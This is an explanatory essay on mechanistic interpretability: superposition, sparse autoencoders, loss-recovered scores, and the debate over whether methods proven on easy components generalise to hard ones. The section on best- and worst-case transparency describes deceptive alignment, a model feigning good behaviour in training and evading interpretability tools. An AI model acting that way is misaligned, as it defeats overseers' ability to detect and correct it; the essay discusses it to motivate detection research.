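# Whether some parts of a neural network are much harder to interpret than others, and whether methods proven on the easy parts work on the hard ones

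## What counts as a component, and what makes one hard to interpret

A neural network learns from data, and nobody writes out the procedures it ends up following. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover those procedures by taking a trained network apart. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as a cycle in which researchers break the network into parts, propose a role for each part, test the proposal, and go back a step if it fails. Researchers have completed the cycle for some neurons, attention heads and circuits in language models, and for a few very small networks. Most of any large network is still unexplained. The remaining parts may be much like the explained ones and just not have been worked on yet, or researchers may have explained the parts they did because those parts were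 easy. Which is true depends a good deal on what counts as a part and what "hard" means.

### Neurons, heads, layers and features

A network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one. The weights, which training adjusts, determine how each layer does this. The numbers in the lists are the network's activations. A neuron is one position in one of these lists, so its activation on a given input is a single number.

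Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a list of numbers for each token position, and predicts the next token from the list at the last position. Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers update these lists. Attention heads move information between positions, while MLP layers process each position separately through a layer of neurons. Both add their outputs to the lists, so later parts of the network work with the sum of everything that came earlier.

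A component is any part of a network that researchers study as a unit. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) surveys the candidates, from whole layers down to single neurons. The architecture defines a finite number of neurons, heads and layers. Researchers also study directions in activation space, which are fixed weighted sums of neuron activations, such as 0.6 times one neuron's activation plus 0.8 times another's. Like a neuron, a direction has a value on every input, but there are infinitely many directions, and the architecture doesn't show which ones are interesting.

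Researchers hope to find a feature in a component, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction. "Is written in French" could be one. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to the program's memory. To understand such a program's instructions, a reverse engineer first has to work out which parts of memory hold which variables, and features correspond to those variables. The term is hard to define precisely, though. Olah counts a car detector as a feature, but he objects to a looser definition on which any function of the input is a feature, because an arbitrary mixture of cars and cats would then qualify.

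A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers credit with one behaviour. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) summarises a much-studied circuit in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. Given a sentence like "John and Mary went to the shop, and Mary gave a drink to", the model should continue with "John". The circuit for this task ends mainly in three attention heads, called "name movers", which copy the right name to the output. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces what the full network does on the task.

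### Why a single neuron or head is often a poor unit

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows one that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. Some neurons in image models detect curves and apparently nothing else, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Mueller and colleagues judge that attention heads are almost always polysemantic, and a whole layer carries so many features that knowing a fact is "in" the layer explains little.

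Their explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. This can work because most features are sparse, meaning they are rarely present. Few texts are in French, for example, and fewer mention a particular actor. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case in which three features, A, B and C, share two neurons. Each feature has a direction in the two-dimensional space of the neurons' activations, at 120 degrees to the other two. To read a feature back, one multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction, adds the two products, and replaces a negative sum with zero.

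| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the reading is exact, even though the three features share only two neurons. When A and B are both present, each is read at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel and the activations are the same as for an empty input, so no method of reading could tell the two cases apart. Such collisions do little harm if the features are rare. Suppose each feature occurs independently in one text in a hundred (an invented figure). About three texts in a hundred then contain at least one feature, and only about one in a hundred of those contains more than one.

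In the neuron columns, neuron 1 goes up for A and down for B or C. Neuron 2 does not respond to A and takes opposite signs for B and C. Someone who studied either neuron alone would find a confusing mix of responses, even though each of the three directions represents just one of A, B and C.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained small networks to compress a set of artificial features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always active, the networks kept only the most important ones, one per dimension. As the features became active less often, the networks added more of them at overlapping angles, sometimes forming triangles like the one above. The researchers said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

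A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, as Shi and colleagues emphasize. Suppose there are two features and two neurons, and the feature directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, yet the feature directions don't overlap, and a change of axes recovers each feature without loss. The neurons look as hard to interpret as those in the triangle, but here the difficulty comes entirely from choosing neurons as the unit.

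### The main tools

The most direct way to learn what a component does is to change its output and see how the model's predictions change. Ablation replaces the output with zeros, or with its average over many texts. Activation patching replaces it with the same component's output on a different input. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model completing "the capital of France is" while some of its activations come from a run on "the capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the patched component carries information about which country is in question. Patching can't show whether the component carries information common to both runs, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Ablation has a worse problem, called self-repair, in which other components compensate for the missing one. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers in GPT-2 Small,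 later heads made up for part of their missing contribution, so the model's predictions changed less than they would have if the later heads had not compensated.

Sparse autoencoders are a way of finding directions when nobody knows in advance which ones to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for these tools, write the basic version as

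$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

where $x$ is the activation vector from the model, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $h$ is usually much longer than $x$; its entries are the "latents", and each has a direction of its own, a column of $W_D$. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises large values in $h$, which pushes most latents to zero on any given input, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Researchers then try to interpret the latents instead of the neurons. A latent may not correspond to a feature of the original model, and the reconstruction always misses some of $x$, which is called the reconstruction error. Transcoders are similar, but they learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so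 they approximate the layer's computation rather than reconstruct its activations.

In automated explanation, a language model reads texts that strongly activate a neuron or latent and writes a short description, such as "names of rivers". A model then uses the description to predict how active the component is on each of a set of new texts. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the score. Karvonen and colleagues use a simpler variant in which the judge predicts only which texts activate the latent, with random texts mixed in as controls. Automation makes it possible to describe thousands of components. But these descriptions cover only what activates a component, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how the component affects the model's output.

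### Loss recovered

To put a number on how much an explanation captures, researchers often use loss recovered. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, so lower is better. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) sets out the three runs that the calculation needs: one with the model untouched, one with the activations at the chosen place ablated, and one with the explanation's output substituted there. Then

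$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\text{loss when ablated} - \text{loss with the explanation}}{\text{loss when ablated} - \text{original loss}}$$

For example, if the original loss is 3.0 and the loss with the component ablated is 3.5, ablation raises the loss by 0.5. If the loss with the explanation in the component's place is 3.1, the explanation recovers 3.5 − 3.1 = 0.4 of that increase, so it scores 0.4 / 0.5 = 80%. A perfect substitute would score 100%, one that matched ablation would score 0%, and one that raised the loss more than ablation would score below zero. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses the same 0% and 100% endpoints to score an autoencoder.

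The score depends heavily on the ablation. If a harsher ablation raised the loss to 5.0, the same explanation would score (5.0 − 3.1) / (5.0 − 3.0), or 95%. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports 98.2% for an autoencoder with 16 million latents, measured against zero ablation, but argues instead for measuring the training compute needed to produce a model with the same loss. Sharkey and colleagues report that, by this measure, inserting the autoencoder reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model with a tenth of its pretraining compute.

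### Four senses of "hard"

People may mean different things when they call a component hard to interpret, and a component can be easy by one standard and hard by another.

Some components have no short description. A neuron that responds to animal faces and car bodies needs a list, and the list for a neuron in a language model may be far longer. Olah warns against expecting short descriptions at all, since by his analogy understanding a network should be at least as difficult as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. Such a component may otherwise be easy to study, because reading the texts that activate it most takes little effort and each item on the list implies a prediction that anyone can test. The result is an accurate list, though it may not feel like understanding.

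In other cases a short description exists but fits only part of the activity. McDougall and colleagues studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. If earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers that word's score. After "All's fair in love and", it lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. To test how much of the head's effect this description covers, they built a version of the head that does nothing else and ran it on ordinary web text. Their measure resembles loss recovered, except that it compares the model's whole set of predictions with the original ones. The simplified head preserved 76.9% of the real head's effect, and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where the head mattered most. They did not explain exactly when the head acts, or how strongly. A score of this kind also can't show whether the missing 23% comes from many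 small irregularities or from a second function that nobody has noticed.

Even an accurate description can be hard to check, because there is no known correct answer to compare it with. Sharkey and colleagues stress how difficult it is to tell a faithful explanation from one that is only plausible. They cite work in which people found plausible meanings for arbitrary directions, and another study in which annotators gave the same directions in BERT, a 2018 language model, very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. Self-repair can also make a true explanation look false. A researcher might correctly say that a certain head copies a name to the output, but reject that explanation after ablating the head and seeing little change, because backup heads have taken over.

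What the description claims also matters. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, and evidence that establishes a weaker claim may not support the stronger ones. The weakest claim is that the activations carry some information about the feature. The next four, in increasing strength, are that one can read the feature accurately, that one has found its actual direction, that a reconstruction can replace the original activations, and that intervening on the feature changes behaviour by the supposed route. The strongest is that the account predicts what happens in cases it was not fitted to.

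A component can also be hard to interpret because finding an explanation takes a lot of work. Testing every component by ablation takes at least one run of the model for each, as Mueller and colleagues point out, and far more runs if components matter in combination. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, and the number of possible groups has 302 digits. Sparse autoencoders avoid that search but require training another network, which typically has more parameters than the layer it is meant to explain. An explanation can be hard to find even when it is short and makes precise predictions. For example, a small transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, like hours on a clock) had learned to turn the numbers into waves and combine those. This method takes only a few lines to write down, but according to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers understood it only in retrospect.

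These complaints call for different remedies. Cheaper labour, human or automated, lowers the cost of interpreting components, but it doesn't provide known correct answers to check the interpretations against. A better choice of unit can replace a long list with several short descriptions, but someone still has to find and test each one. A forecast about whether the hard components can be interpreted therefore means little unless we know which kind of difficulty the forecaster means.

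### Understanding one part and ruling something out everywhere

The components discussed so far were ones somebody picked, but safety questions are often about the whole model. Hubinger (2022), in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, distinguishes these cases. Best-case transparency means choosing a piece of the model and understanding it, for example by answering "what does attention head X do?" Worst-case transparency means being able to answer "does X exist in the model anywhere?", where X might be a piece of knowledge or a hidden goal.

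The question about the head concerns one specific component, while the other asks whether anything in the model has a certain property. One example is enough to answer yes, but a "no" is a claim about everything in the model. If researchers had explained 9,900 of a network's 10,000 components, that would be a great success by the best-case standard. A "no" would still depend on the other 100, and researchers could not safely assume that these resemble the rest if they were left over because they were hard. Even explaining every component might not be enough, since Hubinger allows that the property could lie in the interactions between parts that people understand individually.

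Researchers also cannot always wait for the property to appear in the model's behavior. Hubinger's main worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model looks well behaved because it is pretending to go along with its training. Such a model might misbehave only in situations that are very hard to simulate, so no available input would distinguish it from an honest model. Averaging over ordinary text would hardly reveal the problem, because an explanation could omit a mechanism that acts on one text in a million and still have a loss recovered of almost 100%.

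## The view that hard components will yield to the same methods

Hubinger, who drew the distinction between best-case and worst-case transparency, describes a way to get from the first to the second in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. He suggests that researchers start with the components that are easiest to interpret and work up to harder ones until they understand the whole model. They could then find out whether it contains a hidden goal by inspecting it. If he is right, the unexplained parts of today's networks are mostly parts that nobody has worked on yet.

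### Working outwards from the easiest parts

The programme initially aims for a robust understanding of most of the important pieces of most trained models. Hubinger thinks scale is the only obstacle that existing circuit work has not already faced, and he considers it tractable. For a single very important model, having more researchers apply current techniques might be enough. Doing the same quickly for any model would require automating a good part of the work.

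He makes this claim only about the initial target, which doesn't require understanding every circuit. His scheme allows for expanding from there to the entire model, but he thinks it would be easier to build tools that still work when developers train a model on the tools' output, and then train the model to be transparent everywhere. He also treats deception as a separate and much harder problem, because a deceptive model could use simple strategies to evade the tools.

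Hubinger argues for starting with the easy parts, rather than the safety questions that people care about, because researchers who have never really understood one part of a model will easily fool themselves about the whole. Olah made the same case at more length in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He said that understanding a small enough piece comes down to basic mathematics and logic. He compared such pieces to the axioms of mathematics, which people seldom work from directly but can use to check a disputed claim by tracing it back to them. For instance, if someone claimed that a large cluster of neurons handled social reasoning, others could check the claim against the circuits inside it.

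Olah also said he would never have predicted that about 5% of the last layer of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, concerns geography. A researcher who looked only for expected concepts would have missed this.

This argument is a good reason to study easy components even if the same methods never work on the hard ones, so it isn't evidence about whether they will.

### Curve detectors

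The programme's best-known success is in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Some of its neurons respond to curved edges at a particular orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves:

- Images that researchers optimise to excite a neuron show curves.
- The photographs that excite it most contain curves at the expected orientation.
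- It responds to artificial curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- As researchers rotate a photograph, the neuron gradually stops responding and the one for the next orientation starts.
- The weights leading into it amount to a readable method for detecting curves.
- Later neurons that draw on it respond to things such as circles and spirals.
- Weights written by hand, following the same method, largely reproduce its behaviour.

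Curve detectors work in a fairly simple way. Each one takes input from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer. Its positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so it activates when the earlier detectors respond to a short piece of curve running in the right direction at each point. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights and suppress it.

Writing the weights by hand is the most demanding of the seven tests. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, then compared the hand-built neurons with the original ones on drawn curves, and the two sets responded similarly across a range of sizes and orientations. If the researchers had misunderstood something essential,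 the hand-built network would have failed to detect curves. But the comparison did not test whether the two sets respond differently to other kinds of image.

Even here the explanation is incomplete. Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand, and they can't fully rule out that a rare second kind of image also activates the neurons. *Curve Detectors*, a companion article, examines one neuron, which is active in 11% of cases. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. Almost all strong activations were for curves, but most activations are weak. When the group weighted activations by their size and frequency, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. The group attributed the rest to labelling errors, including faint curves that Cammarata had missed, and to noisy images that activated the neuron by mistake.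 They also found that barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations, which nobody would expect from the description "detects curves".

The researchers said they chose curve detectors because they are a modest step beyond the widely accepted edge detectors, respond to a shape that is easy to draw artificially, and sit only a few layers from the input. Many researchers at the time doubted that meaningful neurons existed, so a clear example was the right way to answer them, but it tells us little about a typical neuron.

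### What the argument assumes

Generalising from curve detectors to whole networks requires assuming that the hard parts consist of the same kinds of structure as the easy ones. Some evidence supports this. One family of neurons in InceptionV1 puzzled researchers until they realised that its members respond to fine texture on one side and smoothness on the other, which helps to find the edges of objects against a blurred background. A circuit for dog heads spans four layers and has separate pathways for heads facing left and right. These pathways suppress each other before a later neuron combines them. After thousands of hours of such work, Olah and colleagues believed that the typical neuron, or in some cases a direction, can be understood, though not always easily.

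Polysemantic neurons are the main evidence against this view. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 connections that researchers can't consider separately. Olah and colleagues called this a major challenge and hoped for a way to "unfold" such neurons into pure features. Sparse autoencoders are a later attempt to do that. To the extent that they work, researchers have made sense of the hard neurons by using a new tool and a different choice of component, which doesn't quite fit the claim of "only scale".

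Coverage figures from the same period are ambiguous. Olah reported in 2020 that his group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. Coverage of the later layers must therefore have been below 30%. The later neurons may be harder to interpret, or the group may have started with the early layers. One of Olah's open questions is awkward for this view, because it concerns networks trained to play Atari games, some of which seemed largely not to learn meaningful features.

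Another assumption is universality, the idea that similar features and circuits form in different networks. If it is true, an explanation of one network will often apply to others, and researchers could eventually compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it is mostly false, Olah and colleagues wrote, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year. They had seen curve detectors in four image models of different designs, and had found some of the same low-level features in networks trained on pictures of places instead of objects, but they called this evidence "anecdotal". In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah added that features differ more in the higher layers. Networks trained on places have neurons for the viewing angle of a building, while those trained on objects have many for dogs and cats. The support for universality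 was therefore strongest in the lower layers, which were already the easiest to understand.

Universality also helps only with components that somebody has explained. It lets researchers apply an explanation from one network to others, but finding the same poorly understood component in every network doesn't make it easier to explain.

Repetition within one network can save labour too. The curve circuits are rotated copies of each other, so researchers can work out one and apply the result to the rest, which Olah said made the job 50 times simpler. But in 2021 the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had, by his estimate, 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, at least two million times as many. A 50-fold saving would still leave a gap of at least 40,000 times, and language models may not have a symmetry as convenient as rotation.

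This creates a need for automation, which Olah regarded as a good fallback but "not my favorite option". This was partly because he liked the idea of humans understanding things. He also worried that most proposals combined immature ideas from alignment research with immature ideas about circuits, which multiplied the ways to fail. He was more comfortable with adding people, and thought it would not be absurd for 1,000 of them to audit an important network. He also hoped that researchers would find larger structures in networks, comparable to tissues in the body, and use them to decide where to look closely. Someone worried about manipulation could then examine the parts involved in social reasoning and skip those that recognise fruit. This would save a great deal of work, but only if researchers could be sure, even in the worst case, that the parts they skipped contained nothing relevant.

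### The valley of confused abstractions

Scale would be less of a problem if stronger networks were also easier to interpret. Hubinger described a theory of this kind in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), warning that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views. In this theory, very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger models are much harder, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. With more capacity, the concepts become clearer again, up to about human-level performance. Beyond that, Olah expected the concepts to stay crisp but become increasingly alien, making models harder to interpret again. Hubinger suspected that this last decline might not happen if the overseer were more capable than an unaided human.

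The dip in the middle became known as the valley of confused abstractions. Olah's evidence that interpretability improves again after this dip was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, a weaker image model.

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubted that the pattern holds for language. *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* records his objection that tiny image models are really hard to interpret, but tiny transformers turned out to be fairly easy, and one-layer transformers are easier than large ones. The post's author replied that this could still fit the curve if one-layer transformers lie before the valley and current large models are still in it. That is possible, but without an independent way to locate the valley's start and end, one could fit almost any observation to the curve.

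Olah replied in the discussion that people shouldn't take the graph too seriously. He had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition, based on unsystematic observations of image models. He had observed that a model that classifies handwritten digits is easy to understand with no hidden layer and very hard to understand with one. Large convolutional models (the usual design for images) are perhaps slightly easier than the one with a hidden layer, AlexNet is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still. He now thought there were several possible reasons for this pattern besides confused concepts. For example, the weaker models might have overfitted their simpler datasets, the stronger ones might have less superposition, or the pattern might be specific to vision. He considered superposition the main factor in language models.

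Another commenter in the thread proposed that text lends itself to clean procedures because it comes in discrete units, while image models must use many parameters to turn their input into anything meaningful. Someone else pointed out that as models improve, the number of abilities researchers can explain might rise even while the explained share falls towards zero. That would be much more welcome to someone who wants to learn how models do things than to someone who has to rule something out. A further comment linked a newer paper, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, so even for image models it is disputed whether interpretability recovers as models improve.

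The theory is also hard to reconcile with the easiest-first programme. If a component is confusing because the model is too weak to form the right concept, there is no clean description of it for researchers to find. They would need a stronger model, and the hard parts of the current one would stay hard.

### From some parts to the rest

Suppose a network has 10,000 components and researchers have explained 100 of them. If they chose the 100 at random and succeeded with every one, that would be strong evidence that their methods work on most of the others. Even if only 3% of the components were beyond those methods, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But if the researchers chose the 100 that looked easiest, they could succeed with every one even if their methods failed on all the other 9,900. An easiest-first programme chooses components this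 way on purpose, which is a separate issue from the complaint that researchers publish hand-picked successes.

Working on the easiest components first can still produce useful evidence if difficulty rises gradually. The effort spent on the latest components is then a fair guide to the effort the next ones will take, provided that researchers record their failures as well as their successes. They could also occasionally try the same methods on a few randomly chosen unexplained components. This would reveal a sharp rise in difficulty long before the easiest-first work reached it.

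Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, deals with a neighbouring problem, namely when a finding about one language model justifies a claim about another. He argues that the field has no clear principles for this. Nobody knows what a representative sample of models would be, and the available ones mostly reflect particular research or commercial interests. He proposes five respects in which mechanisms in different models might correspond:

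| Respect | What would match across models |
|---|---|
| Functional | The components do the same job |
| Developmental | They form at a similar point in training |
| Positional | They sit in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | They interact with other components in similar ways |
| Configurational | They occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights |

Two mechanisms must at least do the same job to count as the same, and matches in other respects add confidence. Trott ultimately wants a theory that uses design properties, such as size and training data, to predict which models will share a mechanism and in which respects.

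Trott tried the scheme on "1-back" attention heads, which attend mainly to the previous token. He used Pythia, a family of open language models, in four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs per size, each using a different random seed. The heads appeared at nearly the same time in every run, after about 1,000 training steps or two billion tokens. Their growth over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. In larger models they appeared slightly earlier and attended more strongly to the previous token. Their location was much less consistent. Even among runs of the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so he can't say whether they contribute the same thing to the models' predictions.

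Results like these would support the claim that a head found in one Pythia model probably has a counterpart in another, but not the claim that methods that worked on that head will work on an unexplained head in the same model. To support the second claim, researchers would need a property that they can measure before explaining a component and that predicts whether their methods will work on it.

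Trott chose 1-back heads because they are simple and useful to almost any language model, and he acknowledges the objection that this makes the test easy. He replies that if findings generalise anywhere, they should generalise here. Curve detectors had a similar role in the easiest-first programme. Failure on them would have been strong evidence against the programme, but success is only modest evidence that the same methods will work on a late-layer neuron that nobody has managed to explain.

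## The view that the unexplained components are different and matter most

Some critics would say that even "modest evidence" is too generous. In their view, researchers have explained the parts of networks that do simple things, while the unexplained parts do different and more complicated things, including whatever makes a strong model capable and whatever might make it dangerous. If so, interpretation gets much harder somewhere between the simple parts and the complicated ones, and success with the simple parts is a poor guide to whether methods will work on the rest. This argument combines points that several people made separately, and some of them might not accept all of it.

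### Successes chosen because they were clear

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, complained in 2023 that cherry-picking was common in mechanistic interpretability. One of his examples was feature visualisation, in which researchers generate an image that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The images at the top of a well-known 2017 article by Olah's group are easy to describe. Casper compared them with arbitrary images from a public collection, made for a deep layer of another image classifier, and found these much harder to interpret. Casper, who often worked with such images, said the hard-to-interpret ones were typical.

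Casper had a similar objection to the early circuits work, including *Zoom In*. A large network contains an enormous number of small groups of connected neurons, and some will fit a coherent story by chance. If, for example, one group in a hundred did, someone who examined 1,000 groups would find about ten. Casper pointed out that the researchers had not corrected for the number of hypotheses they could have tried.

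Casper also objected to the choice of tasks. Researchers described the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 Small as a three-step procedure: find all the names, drop any that occur twice, and output the remaining name. Casper tried a passage in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone. Bob and Charlie each occur twice, so the procedure outputs "Alice". GPT-2 Small correctly answers "Charlie", which the explanation doesn't account for.

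More broadly, Casper argued that a person could easily have guessed a procedure for each task in the best-known circuit studies, whereas people use neural networks for problems where nobody can write one down. This is worse than an ordinary unrepresentative sample, because the property that made these tasks convenient to study also sets them apart from the tasks that matter. He also worried that if researchers judge methods by their best examples, they will develop methods that do well in the best case, while safety depends on the average or worst case.

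An explanation of a hand-picked component could be false, because the researchers noticed an accidental pattern, or true but unrepresentative. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how easily accidental patterns arise. Its title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon that seemed to show activity until the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made. For the paper, researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations still correlated with whether a sentence was favourable, and a simple classifier trained on the activations could predict this with some success. The paper argues that the problem goes deeper than it did with the salmon, because more than one explanation often fits the same record of a network's activity.

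Random networks also make a useful control, and the results are sometimes encouraging. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, reported one such test in a comment on the written dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). His group trained sparse autoencoders on a small Pythia model and on the same model with randomised weights. Most latents from the random network were active on more than 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern, and the best ones responded only to a single word such as "man". The latents from the trained network looked much better. Researchers at Anthropic got a similar result when they inspected the latents. But Ryan Greenblatt, one of the dialogue's participants, recalled that automated explanation scores in the Anthropic test were about as high for the random network, perhaps because latents that respond to a single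 word are easy to predict.

A network with hand-written weights reproduced much of the behaviour of curve detectors, so they can't be dismissed as accidental. Even Casper said that this work and the later study of modular addition left little room for plausible doubt. Curve detectors may not be typical, but they didn't need to be to answer people who doubted that meaningful neurons exist.

Neel Nanda made the same kind of defence in the dialogue, using induction heads. These are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If "B" followed "A" earlier in the text, they predict "B" when "A" appears again. Nanda said that language models could have been a complete mess inside, and that finding induction heads ruled this out. He accepted that these heads might also be evidence against the opposite extreme, that everything inside is clean.

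Buck Shlegeris, who worked with Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, denied that any heads are well explained by saying that they do induction, and guessed that strict induction would recover only 10–20% of the loss. He was equally doubtful about a neuron that responds to French text, because it might do something inexplicable that happens to be useful only in French. Greenblatt added that a model may have many such neurons, which can't all be doing the same job, so much of each one's value probably lies in what the description "detects French" leaves out. Nanda agreed that such neurons have a more complicated role than detecting French. On this account, some of what is hard to interpret is inside components that researchers count as explained.

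The way components are selected for study removes a reason to think typical components are easy to interpret, but it doesn't show that they are hard. A claim that they are much harder than the studied ones needs a further argument.

### How a high score can miss what makes a model strong

Shlegeris said that on the loss recovered metric, which measures improvement from the loss under ablation, GPT-2 Small is already most of the way to GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model at the time. An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore score very well without covering anything that GPT-4 does better than GPT-2 Small, a weak model from 2019.

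For example, suppose a crude baseline that predicts words from their overall frequency has a loss of 7.0, a small model has a loss of 3.0, and a large model has a loss of 2.0. The large model improves on the baseline by 5.0 and the small model by 4.0, which is 80% as much. If researchers replace the whole large model with their explanation of it, and the explanation recovers 80% of the large model's improvement, its loss is 7.0 − 0.8 × 5.0 = 3.0, the same as the small model's. The researchers might have explained only what the two models have in common.

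In general, if $L_0$, $L_S$ and $L_L$ are the losses of the baseline, the small model and the large model, an explanation has to recover more than

$$t = \frac{L_0 - L_S}{L_0 - L_L}$$

before it predicts text better than the small model. If it recovers a share $r$, the part of the large model's advantage over the small one that survives is

$$\frac{r - t}{1 - t}$$

When the threshold $t$ is close to 100%, small differences in the score matter a great deal:

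| Loss recovered | Advantage that survives if the threshold is 80% | Advantage that survives if the threshold is 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | none | none (worse than the small model) |
| 90% | 50% | none (worse than the small model) |
| 98% | 90% | none |
| 99% | 95% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

The 98% column uses a figure from Greenblatt. He estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98% of its performance on web text, measured from a baseline of simple word statistics, would perform no better than GPT-3.5, its predecessor. He thought about 99% was the right standard for large models. Greenblatt called this "napkin math" and said he should double-check the numbers, and nobody in the dialogue had measured the figure. A different figure would change how discouraging the argument is, but not its direction.

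Shlegeris therefore worries that an explanation that recovers 90% may cover only abilities that were never a safety concern, since weaker models have them too. Nanda asked whether it would help to measure the share of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-2 that an explanation recovers. Shlegeris replied that this only changes the scale, and researchers would still have to decide what score is high enough.

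An explanation that scores below the threshold may still capture some of what distinguishes the strong model. For example, it might capture an advanced ability and lose points on basic grammar. Greenblatt accepted this, but said the problem is that nobody can tell from the score. The arithmetic is also simplest for an explanation of an entire model. Greenblatt later said he meant his 99% figure to apply to single components as well, which requires the further assumption that the strong model's additional ability is spread through the unexplained remainder of many components. If that ability were concentrated in a few components, a mediocre score on the others would matter much less.

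He said he would be impressed if researchers applied their approach to every component of GPT-2 Medium and could explain arbitrary ones well enough to match the performance of GPT-2 Small, the next size down. This would also answer much of the complaint about selection, because the researchers couldn't choose which components to explain.

Nanda found the arithmetic compelling, and said he would be notably less optimistic if interpretability needed 99%. He expected models to be a big stack of boring heuristics that interact in odd ways, which would make such a high score extremely hard to reach. But he doubted that lost performance always means the explanation is incomplete. Any substitution puts the model in a state that did not occur in training. For example, replacing a head's output with its average can upset the step that rescales activations before the next layer, and an earlier head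 may normally cancel part of a later head's output. Some of the lost performance could therefore come from clumsy ablation, even if the explanation is right.

Shlegeris saw no reason to attribute the low score to the ablation when the explanation might be wrong in some important way. Greenblatt was open to a test in which researchers retrain the rest of the model around the explanation, or fit a simple correction on top of it. If performance returned, that would suggest the explanation was better than its score. The result would be inconclusive, though, because the retrained parts could learn to compute what the explanation leaves out. Nanda agreed that it would be very bad if the unexplained half of a component contained a different algorithm. His reply gives a reason to think that scores understate some explanations, but it can't show what the unexplained half contains.

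Nanda had a more promising reply. He thought the safety-relevant difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 came from a few crucial places where GPT-4 gets something right and GPT-3.5 gets it wrong, rather than from GPT-4 being 1% better everywhere. He cited a study in which larger models differed from smaller ones mainly by predicting more tokens almost perfectly, though he noted that the models in it were much smaller than GPT-3.5.

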